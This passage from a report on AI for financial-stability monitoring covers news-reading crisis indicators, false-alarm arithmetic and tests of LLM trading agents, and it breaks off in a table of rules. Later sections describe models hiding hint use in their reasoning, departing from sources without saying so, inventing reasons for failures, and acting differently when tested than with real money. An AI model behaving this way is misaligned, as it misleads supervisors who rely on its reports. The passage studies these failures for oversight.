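In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) added a language model. They studied the exchange rate between the euro and the yen. Traders can exchange these currencies directly or through the dollar. If a euro buys $1.10 and a dollar buys 150 yen, a euro should buy 165 yen. When the direct price differs, traders can profit from the gap, and their trades normally close it within seconds. Larger gaps suggest that traders lack the money or willingness to close them. The researchers measured how much the gap varied from minute to minute each day, then averaged this over 20 days.

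Their forecasts came from a recurrent neural network, which processes data in order and carries information forward from earlier days. It used 125 daily series, including exchange rates, bond yields, share indices and option prices, to forecast the 20-day average starting 60 business days later. The network also gave each series a weight that changed daily, so the researchers could see which ones influenced a forecast. They trained it on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the next three and a half years.

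The network's forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in the outcome and contained information that a simple benchmark lacked. But the benchmark, which did little more than carry the latest value forward, had a smaller typical error, both over the whole test and on ten dates linked to market stress. The difference in error was 39% of the outcome's standard deviation. Aquilina and colleagues describe this as small, but it seems substantial for a tool meant to replace a much simpler one.

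These findings are compatible because the 53% comes from a line that the researchers fitted to the test results afterwards. On that line, for every 1 the forecast rose, the outcome rose by only about 0.47 on average. The network was therefore better at predicting when stress would rise than how high it would go, and nobody in 2021 could have known how to correct its forecasts.

The network's forecasts showed signs of trouble before the gilt crisis and especially before the bank failures of March 2023. The network essentially missed the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, although its training data included that period. Aquilina and colleagues write that dysfunction is very likely to follow when the network forecasts it. They base this claim on a graph, without defining an alarm or counting false alarms.

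### What the language model added

The network could identify unusual series but not explain them, so the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news items from the first half of July 2023. They told it which series the network had flagged, such as the price of insuring against moves in the Swiss franc, and asked for the three developments a supervisor should watch. The first on its list was related to the sharp rise in US government bond yields that peaked that October.

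Aquilina and colleagues chose this model because they believed its training data ended in early 2023, before the event. But according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the data ran to January 2025. Gemini could have picked out the right articles because it had been trained on accounts of what happened next. The researchers told it to use only the attached articles, but such instructions don't remove what a model has memorised.

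In another demonstration, a language model summarised 200 to 300 articles from each of the two business days before the market turmoil of 5 August 2024. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets elsewhere, and a rising yen forced them to sell. The summary for 1 August included a warning that this could happen. But the three main items in the summary for 2 August were falling US bond yields, falling Asian shares and hedge funds' bets against shares, and none was about the yen.

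The prompts in both demonstrations asked for three dangers, so the models would have listed three dangers on a quiet day too. A fair test would include many calm days and have supervisors judge the lists without knowing which days came before trouble. It would also compare lists made with and without the network's flagged series, to show whether the flags helped. The researchers present the August example as an illustration, not a formal test. For now, the language model gives an analyst a quick reading list, which could still be useful.

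### A European Central Bank indicator

In 2026 researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) tested news reading on a much larger scale. In *A SPOT in the dark*, Kellner, Lang and colleagues divide crisis risk into vulnerabilities, such as heavy borrowing, and triggers. Their indicator covers the triggers, which are events such as a war or a bank failure that could turn vulnerabilities into a crisis.

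They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about a million Financial Times articles from January 2005 to May 2026. The model first removed articles that weren't mainly about economics or finance, leaving 654,000. It then picked out about 146,000 that described a possible trigger for serious harm to the euro area. It scored each of these from 0 to 3 for probability and from 0 to 3 for severity. The indicator for a month is

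SPOT = sum of (probability × severity) / number of economic articles

If 20 of 100 articles describe a trigger and each scores 2 on both scales, SPOT is 20 × (2 × 2) / 100, or 0.8. If the number of such articles doubles and the new ones all score 3 on both scales, SPOT rises to 2.6. The researchers then average the indicator over three months, so a sudden jump first appears at a third of its size.

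Kellner and colleagues report that SPOT rose before the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and peaked around the start of each. It also improved estimates of how badly the economy might do in the next quarter and the next year. It improved them more than established measures of financial stress, volatility and political risk did, and worked better still when combined with measures of vulnerability. This is good evidence that the articles contain useful information about the economy, but because the tests were about predicting economic growth, they don't show that SPOT could warn of a sudden break in one market.

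One of the paper's examples shows how a warning can come late. An article from April 2025 reported that US tariffs had set off a $2.5 trillion fall in share prices. The model gave the article the top score for probability and severity, and predicted the harm would come in one to three months. That timing may have been right for the euro area's economy, but investors in US shares had already lost the money.

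GPT-4o-mini's training data ran to October 2023, so it covered most of the period. Kellner and colleagues point out that the model only labels articles, which should leave less room for hindsight than asking it for a forecast. They also told it to ignore later events. But as Lopez-Lira and colleagues warned, hindsight can affect labels too. The increase in 2026, during the war in the Middle East, is cleaner evidence because it came well after the cutoff. The model correctly attributed that increase to geopolitical events, but the war was already front-page news.

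The researchers suggest applying the method to information that supervisors collect privately, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026). That would address the main weakness of relying on news, since some of this information covers borrowing that no newspaper reports.

Other central banks are exploring different uses. In her June speech, Breeden said AI agents could combine many kinds of data to produce scenarios of how things might go wrong, perhaps using a simulated copy of the financial system. The Bank of England is also working with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank on experimental simulations of what makes trading agents herd. Supervisors could eventually learn from this work when agreement between models is dangerous.

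### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate signal produces mostly false alarms if stress is rare. Suppose stress occurs in 2% of weeks, and a signal fires in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of calm ones. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the results would be:

| | Signal fires | Signal stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Calm | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

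Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of weeks with stress, c is the share of stress weeks that the signal catches, and f is the share of calm weeks in which it fires. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

The signal is still informative. An alarm raises the estimated chance of stress from 2% to 14%, and a week without one lowers it to about 0.5%. But the supervisor would get about six alarms a year, and on average fewer than one would be right. Staff could easily start to ignore them.

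The 80% may also overstate how useful the signal is. Stress weeks usually come in clusters, so the 20 weeks might belong to only four or five episodes. If there were four, a signal could miss the first week of each, catch all the later ones and still reach 80%, even though an early warning has to come before the first week.

### Choosing when to sound the alarm

Most signals produce a score, and the supervisor sets the threshold at which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more stress but causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss stress compared with raising a false alarm.

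Suppose a false alarm causes 1 unit of harm, and a stress week causes M units more harm if the supervisor doesn't act than if it does. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of stress is above 1 / (1 + M). An alarm that is right 14% of the time therefore justifies action if M is 10, where the threshold is about 9%, but not if M is 5, where it is about 17%.

The table compares the signal above with a stricter and a looser version over the same 1,000 weeks. The last three columns give the total cost of mistakes for different values of M.

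| Threshold | Stress weeks caught | False alarms | M = 5 | M = 20 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 of 20 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 10 of 20 | 20 | 70 | 220 | 1,020 |
| Middle | 16 of 20 | 98 | 118 | 178 | 498 |
| Loose | 19 of 20 | 294 | 299 | 314 | 394 |

The strict threshold costs least when M is 5, the middle one when M is 20, and the loose one when M is 100. When M is 5, the middle threshold is worse than having no signal.

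A supervisor can require different levels of evidence for different responses. A weak signal can justify phoning ten fund managers to ask how much cash they have, because this takes little effort. A public warning or an emergency purchase of bonds needs much stronger evidence, because it can do real damage if it is unnecessary. Language models still produce many doubtful warnings, so their most sensible use is probably to prompt calls to fund managers.

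### Why past crises are a poor test

To measure how often a signal catches crises, a developer will naturally test it on past ones, but there have been very few. A signal that catches only half of all crises has about a 19% chance of catching at least four of any five. If a developer tries ten such signals and their results are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will do this well, and the developer can then publish that one with a convincing graph.

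Language models make this problem worse because their training data may include how past crises ended. Testing them only on dates after their training cutoffs avoids this, but leaves even fewer crises to test on, perhaps none.

Acting on an alarm can also change the outcome. Suppose an alarm in early September 2022 had led the Bank of England to persuade pension schemes to send the LDI funds more cash. If that had prevented the crisis, the alarm would have counted as false. A public alarm can also cause the crisis it predicts if investors sell in response, an example of Soros's reflexivity. Firms may also learn which phrases raise a model's score and remove them from their filings. A replay of the past includes none of these reactions.

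### Danielsson's argument and the replies

Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, doubts that AI can learn enough about crises to be reliable in one. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Danielsson, 2025) notes that AI depends on data, and that nearly all of the huge amount the financial system produces every day describes ordinary conditions. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), a presentation at the BIS, put the frequency of crises at one in 43 years. If the signal described above had to identify the week in which such a crisis began, only about one alarm in 280 would be right.

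More years of data would not fully solve this, because each crisis differs in detail from the last. After a crisis, authorities and firms fix the weaknesses it exposed, so the next one starts somewhere else. Firms also respond strategically to what the authorities do, and Danielsson suspects that even the firms don't know how they would react to extreme stress. He argues that people come to trust AI because it does simple tasks well in normal times, so they may rely on it most in a crisis, when it is least reliable.

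The most useful data may not exist. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) give the example of the 2008 crisis. Nobody had deliberately collected the data that would have revealed the weaknesses that led to it, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the data that did exist.

One reply is that supervisors also care about stress much milder than a crisis. The BIS researchers forecast measures that change every day, which gives a model thousands of observations. This works if severe stress develops the same way as mild stress, which may not be true. Once a fund runs out of cash, it has to sell, however cheap its assets are, and data from periods when every fund had enough cash contain no such sales. The network's failure to forecast the pandemic also fits Danielsson's argument, though no financial data could have contained much warning of a new virus.

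Machine learning has a mixed record of predicting full crises. In slides on this research, Gelos, who co-wrote the BIS study that used Gemini, cites one study in which machine learning predicted banking crises poorly and two that had better results for more broadly defined financial crises.

Another reply applies only to language models, whose training data include accounts of crises in many countries over several centuries. Some causes recur, such as heavy borrowing and forced sales, so a model could use this knowledge to recognise a known weakness in an unfamiliar market. This is plausible, and it gives language models an advantage over a system trained only on recent prices. But nobody can test it properly on past crises, because a model may recall which weaknesses turned out to matter.

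Human experts have seen few crises too, so scarce data is not by itself a reason to prefer them. But Danielsson argues that people differ more from one another than AI systems do, which makes them less likely to all miss the same danger. He still recommends that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them to those of financial firms, partly to detect stress faster. His argument is strong against trusting a model to predict when a rare crisis will come, but much weaker against using one to find fragile borrowers or monitor milder stress.

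### What forecasting contests show

Language models have recently become much better at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

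Although the two groups tied on average, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding more models made the forecast worse. Agreement among many models is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right, even if it reveals crowding. A supervisor also has to choose its models before it knows which will do best.

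The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The institute notes that the margins of error overlap a good deal. *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, compares 527 forecasters with the market prices they were shown for some questions. It finds that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. A supervisor who can already see the market price learns nothing from a warning that only repeats it.

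Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, takes this objection further in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, and describes a case in which its own forecasters rightly ignored a market move about the US central bank. This is a danger for an early-warning signal because prices are often calm before a crisis. But the danger depends on how the supervisor builds the system, and a supervisor could withhold prices from the model and compare its forecast with the market afterwards.

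Skill in these contests may not carry over to predicting rare market breaks. Typical questions in the spring Metaculus round were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Public information helps a lot with such questions, and a forecaster can look up many similar cases. A market break often depends on private loans and has few close precedents. The organisers also write the contest questions, so the bots never have to notice a danger that nobody has named. And the normal contests don't require bots to update their forecasts, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*, whereas a warning system has to update constantly.

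The contests are more relevant to the events that lead up to a crisis, because they have tested forecasts of that kind of event. A supervisor could ask a language model whether thirty-year yields will rise by half a percentage point within a month, or whether an exchange will demand more collateral. These events happen often enough for a forecaster to build up a record. The supervisor could combine the model's answers with its own data on who would run short of cash, since the model can't find that data itself.

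### How to try out a signal

A supervisor that wants to use such a signal should first run it for a few years without relying on it. Before the trial, it should write down what counts as stress, how far ahead the signal must warn, and what score counts as an alarm, because otherwise almost any alarm can later seem to have predicted something. For example, it might define stress as a published index of market liquidity being worse than in 98% of weeks over the past decade, and count an alarm as useful only if it comes one to eight weeks earlier.

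The supervisor should also fix the model version, the prompt and the news sources. Using an open model that it can store helps, because a provider can't change or withdraw it. If the supervisor switches models, it should run both for several months and keep separate records. It should record every week's score, including weeks when nothing happens, in a dated file that the team running the trial can't edit. For model agreement, it should record every model's answer so that it learns what normal agreement looks like.

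The comparison should include indicators that cost almost nothing. One is a forecast that stress will stay at its current level, which had smaller errors than the BIS network. Another is a forecast from recent market returns and volatility. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026) uses this second forecast as the benchmark for a machine-learning index of US share prices that gives the probability of high stress one month ahead. The index was more accurate than the benchmark on out-of-sample data. The supervisor should require a language model combined with these indicators to perform better than the indicators alone, because a signal that only matches them isn't worth its cost.

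Scoring needs care when stress is rare. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for stress, 0 for calm), so lower is better. If stress occurs in 2% of weeks, a forecaster that always gives 0% scores 0.0200, and one that always gives 2% scores 0.0196. The signal from the earlier example, which gives 14% after an alarm and 0.5% otherwise, scores about 0.0177. These scores are so close that a useless forecaster can look excellent, so the supervisor should also report the share of stress episodes caught, the number of false alarms and how early each correct alarm came.

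Ideally, policymakers should not see the signal during the trial, so that it can't affect the outcome. A supervisor may find it hard to defend withholding the signal if it fires and a crisis follows. The supervisor could instead allow limited responses, such as calls to fund managers, and record each response and what it found. If a call reveals that a fund is about to run out of cash, the signal was useful even if no crisis follows. The supervisor should score those weeks separately.

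A two-year trial would include about 102 calm weeks and two stressful ones. That is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about three percentage points, but two stressful weeks are far too few to estimate how many crises the signal would catch. Running the trial in 20 markets would give about 40 stressful weeks, though many would coincide and so add less information. A short trial can therefore rule out a signal that fires too often or adds no information beyond volatility, but it can't show that a signal would catch the next crisis. A signal that passes the trial is worth using alongside the supervisor's other indicators, and the supervisor should keep recording its performance for as long as anyone uses it.

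## Tests that separate understanding from repeated correlations

If a signal only prompts phone calls, counting its correct alarms is enough to judge it. An agent that places orders needs a harder test, because it can build a good record by relying on patterns that will fail when conditions change.

### Good predictions from a wrong law

Planetary orbits are useful for studying this problem because physicists know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, so that it could predict that force elsewhere.

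The network's answers were poor. A network that had learned Newton's law should have done well, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, they got a different one in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. They found the correct law all five times when they used answers from a simple program that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

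Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They almost always proposed legal moves. But when one had to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the same moves legal, because it had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. The models mostly did badly at predicting the force at the other moments. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt didn't say the numbers were forces and because newer models may do better.

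Transformers can avoid this failure. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) used ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the training data and limited how many past positions the network could use. The network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done, when it had a long history, but it learned Newton's forces when it had only the most recent positions.

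A tester will therefore learn little from asking more questions of the kind a system already answers well, and more from setting a new task that requires knowing the cause. For an agent that forecasts bond prices, the task could be to estimate how many bonds a fund would have to sell after a shock.

### Five tests and their loopholes

The four marks of understanding suggest five tests. Each has a loophole, so a supervisor needs several of them.

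| Test | Mark it checks | What a pass shows | How a system could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close variants and repeated tries | Ignores irrelevant changes | Its decisions don't depend on wording or luck | It always gives the same answer |
| One changed fact | Responds to relevant changes | Its decision depends on that fact | It reacts to alarming words |
| Question about an intervention | Responds to relevant changes | It can work out the effect of an action | It remembers the textbook answer |
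| Simulated market with a changed rule | States when a pattern will fail | It can revise a pattern before new data arrive | It expects every new rule to cause trouble |
| Forecasts recorded before the event | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | Its probabilities are meaningful, and it didn't remember the outcomes | It always quotes the usual frequency |

### Close variants and repeated tries

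The tester writes several versions of one case, with the same relevant facts but different names, units or order, and runs each version several times. The agent passes the case only if every reply is right. The tester also includes cases with different right answers, so that an agent can't pass them all by always giving the same answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated runs and related questions, the average fell to 85.8%.

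The size of that drop may not carry over to trading. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which few trading agents need. But small error rates matter more for an agent that works all day. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row and a 5% chance of being right 100 times in a row. On the first platform that Barton and colleagues studied, 3,505 agents called their model 7.5 million times in 21 days, or about 100 times a day each.

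To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 299 tries without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

### One changed fact

Suppose an agent has to estimate the chance that an LDI fund will be forced to sell gilts within a week of a jump in yields. The tester varies how quickly pension schemes can send the fund cash, both for a fund with large loans and for one with none.

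| | Cash arrives the same day | Cash takes ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Fund with large loans | Forced sales unlikely | Forced sales likely |
| Fund with no loans | No forced sales | No forced sales |

An agent that reacts only to the delay will raise its estimate for both funds. If its estimate rises from 10% to 70% for the indebted fund and from 2% to 5% for the other fund, the difference between the two changes is 57 percentage points. If both estimates rise by 30 points, the difference is zero, which suggests that the agent didn't connect the delay with the loans.

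If a tester using a real event changes a company's announcement but leaves the later share price in the prompt, that price still reflects the original announcement. Li and colleagues altered prices, market indicators or news in past cases while preserving properties such as volatility.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) describes a weaker test, in which the researchers delayed agents' trading decisions. Longer delays hurt performance, and the researchers reasonably concluded that the agents weren't acting at random. But a trend-following rule would also do worse if it traded on old prices.

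### Questions about an intervention

A margin requirement is the minimum share of a position that investors must pay for with their own money. Exchanges tend to raise it when prices are already swinging, so higher requirements may coincide with falling prices in past data even when they didn't cause the fall.

The tester can instead ask what would happen if an exchange raised the requirement from 15% to 25% on a calm day. A fund that holds £100 million of assets, with £20 million of its own money, would have to sell £20 million of them, because £20 million is 25% of £80 million. If £40 million were its own money, it would not have to sell anything. The new requirement may push prices down this week but make the next crash milder, because funds will have borrowed less. An agent that has memorised only one of these effects will give the same answer whichever fund or time horizon the tester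 asks about.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun et al., 2025) tested 19 models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. In one task, each model received a finding from one setting and had to predict whether a similar effect elsewhere was positive, negative, absent or mixed. For example, given a subsidy's effect on insurance take-up in a Chinese province, the model had to predict the effect in an American insurance exchange.

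The models averaged 75%, but a program that copied the first finding would have scored 70%. In the 30% of cases where the two findings differed, the models averaged 44%. They did 11.5 percentage points better on those cases when they didn't see the first finding, so the familiar pattern misled them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 81% of those cases right.

These questions are hard for people too. On a small sample of the cases with differing findings, three economists got 47% right and the commercial models got 36%. The answers come from published studies, so a high score also needs to be checked, because a model may have memorized them.

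### Simulated markets and recorded forecasts

In a simulated market, the tester writes the rules and can run every alternative, which nobody can do with a real crash. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that includes a trader with borrowed money and a market maker. A large sale starts a crash. Depending on the version, the trader then has to sell, the market maker offers to buy less, or both happen.

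Before the crash, a language model chooses whether to make the indebted trader sell half of its position early or to place a standing order to buy. The simulator runs both remedies, so the researchers can calculate the model's regret exactly, meaning the gap between the result of its choice and the better of the two results.

In 24 new markets, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the better remedy 30 times out of 48 when it had only a description and data from a calm period. When it could first run experiments on a copy of the market, it chose the better remedy 37 times out of 48, and its average regret fell by 57%. The researchers had fixed this comparison before they created the markets, which makes a lucky result less likely.

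The study also included a placebo condition, in which every experiment returned the same results from a different market. Luna chose correctly 33 times in this condition, and the difference in regret between real and placebo experiments was within the margin of error. Luna may therefore have benefited partly from seeing what crashes look like in general. The records for two other versions of GPT-5.6 were too incomplete to compare.

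Lu and colleagues kept the rules fixed within each market. Testing whether an agent can tell when a pattern will fail requires changing a rule partway through, as in the worked test below.

In the last test, the agent forecasts real markets, and its forecasts are recorded before the outcomes are known, like the scores in a warning signal's trial. If the agent's confidence is accurate, it will usually get between 72 and 88 right out of 100 independent forecasts made with 80% confidence. Results vary more in smaller samples, so a small sample could hide a large error in the agent's confidence. The agent should also forecast better than a program that always gives an event's usual frequency as its probability.

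Some of these forecasts should be conditional, such as "if the thirty-year yield rises half a point in a week, LDI funds will sell at least £5 billion of gilts." The tester can score such a forecast only when its condition occurs, which may take years. Simulations are useful partly because the tester can create the condition immediately.

### A worked test

Suppose a tester uses simulated markets to check whether an agent understands forced selling. Each market has one bond and one fund that borrowed to buy it. The fund's own money must be at least 20% of its assets. If that share falls below 20%, the fund has to sell bonds and repay part of its loan until it meets the minimum again. Every £1 million it sells lowers the bond's price by 0.2%.

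The agent reads these rules and the results of 200 past markets, each with a different fund and a shock that cut the bond's price by 5%. In some markets the shock left the fund below 20%, and the fund's sales pushed the price down much further. In the others the price fell by only about 5%.

Halfway through the test, a notice raises the minimum to 25%. Before any trading under the new rule, the agent receives the accounts of 100 new funds, half of them similar to Fund A in the table and half to Fund B. For each fund, it states the probability that a 5% shock will turn into a total fall of more than 7.5%.

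| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the shock | £100 million | £100 million |
| Own money before the shock | £25 million | £40 million |
| Own money after the shock | £20 million (21% of assets) | £35 million (37% of assets) |
| Total price fall with a 20% minimum | 5% | 5% |
| Total price fall with a 25% minimum | 10% | 5% |

With £20 million of its own money, Fund A can hold only £80 million of bonds under the new rule, so it sells £15 million. The sale lowers the price by another 3%, which costs the fund £2.4 million and forces it to sell a further £7.2 million. The sales shrink with each round, and the price ends about 10% below where it started. Small random trades make the outcomes slightly uncertain. The tester also varies the names and sizes of the funds.

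For comparison, the tester fits a simple statistical model to the 200 past markets. In those markets, prices fell hard when a fund dropped below 20%, so the model predicts a small fall for both kinds of fund and gets about 50 of the 100 right. Adding the minimum as an input wouldn't help, because it was 20% in every past market. An agent that always predicts a deeper crash under a stricter rule also gets about 50 right, because it is wrong about funds like B.

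An agent passes if it forecasts at least 80 of 100 markets correctly, where a correct forecast gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%. An agent whose true accuracy is 70% has about a 2% chance of passing, while one with 90% accuracy is almost certain to pass. With only 20 markets and a pass mark of 16, the 70% agent would pass about 24% of the time. The tester can also run each question four times and require all four answers to be right. An agent would then need to be right on about 97% of single tries to get 90% of the markets right, if its errors are independent.

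The agent should also state in advance when its predictions would fail. For example, it might state that Fund A would not have to sell if its investors could send enough cash within a day. The tester then runs some markets in which they can. As a placebo, the tester sends another set of funds a notice that changes only the date format of the lender's reports. The agent's forecasts for those funds should be the same as under the old rule.

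A pass would show that the agent can apply a new rule to unfamiliar accounts before it sees any results. A short program that compares two percentages could also pass, and it would correctly represent the cause in this one mechanism, but other mechanisms need their own tests.

This version is also easier because it draws attention to the rule that matters. A tester could make it harder by hiding the notice among twenty others and looking only at the agent's trades. An agent that understands the danger should hold fewer bonds in markets with funds like A than in markets with funds like B.

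### Why stated reasons are weak proof

Reading an agent's reasoning would be much easier than running all these tests. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call these steps faithful if they reflect what determined the answer.

A common test is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether a model that relies on it mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a study of 12 open models that found faithfulness rates from about 40% to 90%.

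Similar failures occur without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the chain of thought left out an important part of the decision, though it gave no false reason. A trading agent could likewise write about a company's profits without mentioning that it noticed the share only because the screen displayed it first.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models had to stay faithful to a source text. A Claude Sonnet model often argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically reasoned about the document's structure without mentioning that it had departed from the source. A supervisor who read only that reasoning would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

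*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A step-by-step calculation of forced sales is therefore probably better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a paragraph defending a simple decision to buy.

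A model's reasons can be sound and still leave out the main risk. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that favoured pairs of shares that tend to move together and gave a separate reason for each company. Someone checking each reason separately could have approved them all without noticing that the shares were likely to fall together.

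The supervisor may not get the model's original reasoning. According to *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, AI providers generally don't return it, so the researchers analysed the explanations in the agents' reports. Xia and colleagues warn that a model may invent a strategic reason for a random failure, and they recommend checking its account against logs that nobody can alter. Such logs can prove what an agent wrote and when, but not that the written reason caused the trade.

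Stated reasons are still useful for choosing what to test. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a method that changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If an agent's stated reason for selling the drug maker's shares is that the failed drug was so important, the tester can make the drug a minor product. An agent that still sells everything probably had another reason. Wang's experiment similarly removed the news, and agents that often gave news as their reason did no worse without it.

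### Behaviour in tests and in use

In her June speech, Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real life. A model may detect a test from its invented company names, round numbers or unusually complete information. An agent that has learned to be careful in tests could then take larger risks with real money.

The difference can also have an ordinary cause, such as a test that leaves out the agent's notes, its search tools or the instructions its owner added later. Testing the model alone would have missed how the displayed assets influenced the agents that Barton and colleagues followed. A firm may also adjust its agent until it passes a known test, which makes the result a poor guide to how the agent will behave outside that test.

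The tester can narrow the gap between testing and trading by running the complete agent on live market data with its orders disconnected from the exchange. The tester can then mix a few test cases, written in the same format as real ones, into the agent's ordinary work, and compare its decisions in these cases with its logged decisions in similar real situations. A large difference means the test results don't describe the agent that is trading. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the most important situations may not have occurred yet.

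### Why populations need their own tests

Suppose 20 agents that have passed the worked test trade in a market with Fund A under the new rule. Each correctly predicts that the fund will have to sell if a shock arrives, so each sells £1 million of bonds to reduce its own risk. Their combined sales of £20 million lower the price by 4%. Fund A's assets are now worth £96 million, of which £21 million, or 22%, is its own money, so it has to start selling. The price ends about 8% lower, even though no shock arrived.

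A test of any one of these agents would have shown a sensible sale that moved the price by 0.2%. The crash results from how many agents there are and how similar their decisions are, which a test of one agent cannot measure. To find the danger, a tester has to vary the number of agents and the models they use, and see when losses jump.

Averaging the results of individual tests doesn't solve this problem. Saxena and colleagues found that a single average agent could not easily reproduce the price movements in their mixed markets. Wang and Saxena used a method that needs less computation, simulating hundreds of agents from each model's separate decisions. This method can show how many similar orders the market can absorb, but its agents follow fixed patterns, so they can't adapt to one another the way Gemini 3 Flash did in *Machine Spirits* when it began to follow the trend.

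Central banks are building their own population test, the simulation project that Breeden mentioned in June 2026. The BIS announced the project, a collaboration with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, on 4 June. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare portfolio managers that follow written rules with ones that use language models, under controlled conditions. The researchers will study how the language-model managers interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS poster, they also want to examine how agents amplify stress and explore interventions that might change the agents' behaviour.

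The rule-based managers are a useful control. If both kinds of manager sell together when losses reach a limit, the limit is the likely cause, and replacing the language models wouldn't help. If only the language-model managers sell together, the models or their shared information should be investigated further. But the project mainly studies correlated behaviour, and managers can behave differently from one another without understanding the market. Because the project focuses on portfolio choices, its findings may also be less relevant to agents that trade from minute to minute. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report, but the BIS page still lists the project as ongoing and gives no results.

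### How far simulations resemble real markets

Simulations leave out much of what makes real markets difficult. The market in *CrashGym* has one asset, whose true value never changes, and no news arrives. The researchers scheduled liquidity to drop at the moment of the shock. They claim only that their results carry over to other markets built the same way.

Trading rules that look minor can also decide the outcome of a test. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the agents and their payoffs the same and changed only the trading rules, for example by letting sellers instead of buyers post prices. The results changed by an amount comparable to the large differences between model families. A supervisor who tests an agent under only one set of rules could therefore mistake an effect of those rules for a property of the model. Repeating the test under several sets of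 rules reduces this risk.

More detail doesn't always make a simulation more useful. Lu and colleagues scored decisions using simulated crashes that included a trader whose strategy changed with its profits. They also built a simpler version of the market without this feature. In an exploratory check on 48 cases, a program used the simpler version to choose between two remedies and chose correctly 47 times. For that decision, the simulation only had to rank the two remedies correctly. But both versions came from the same simulator, so the result doesn't show that either would rank remedies correctly for a real market.

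A supervisor can check a simulation against real events. For example, a simulated gilt market that starts with the loans and cash that LDI funds had in September 2022 should produce forced sales about as large as the real ones when yields rise. If it doesn't, an agent's score in that market is weak evidence of how it would handle a real crisis. Even a match would cover only one crisis, whose outcome the designers knew when they built the simulation.

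Failing such a test is usually more informative than passing it. An agent that can't predict forced sales when it is given the fund's accounts and the lender's rule is unlikely to do better in a real market, where both are private. Before concluding that an agent lacks understanding, the tester should check that it read the accounts correctly and could produce a valid reply, because a formatting error can look the same.

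## What supervisors can require and where the rules fall short

Supervisors can ask firms for such tests without a new law on artificial intelligence, because rules written for older trading algorithms already cover an LLM trading agent that sends orders. These rules work best for harm that one firm could cause and prevent by itself, and less well when the danger comes from the model's supplier or from other firms' agents.

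### Rules that already reach LLM trading

| Rule | Date | Main demand | Mostly outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
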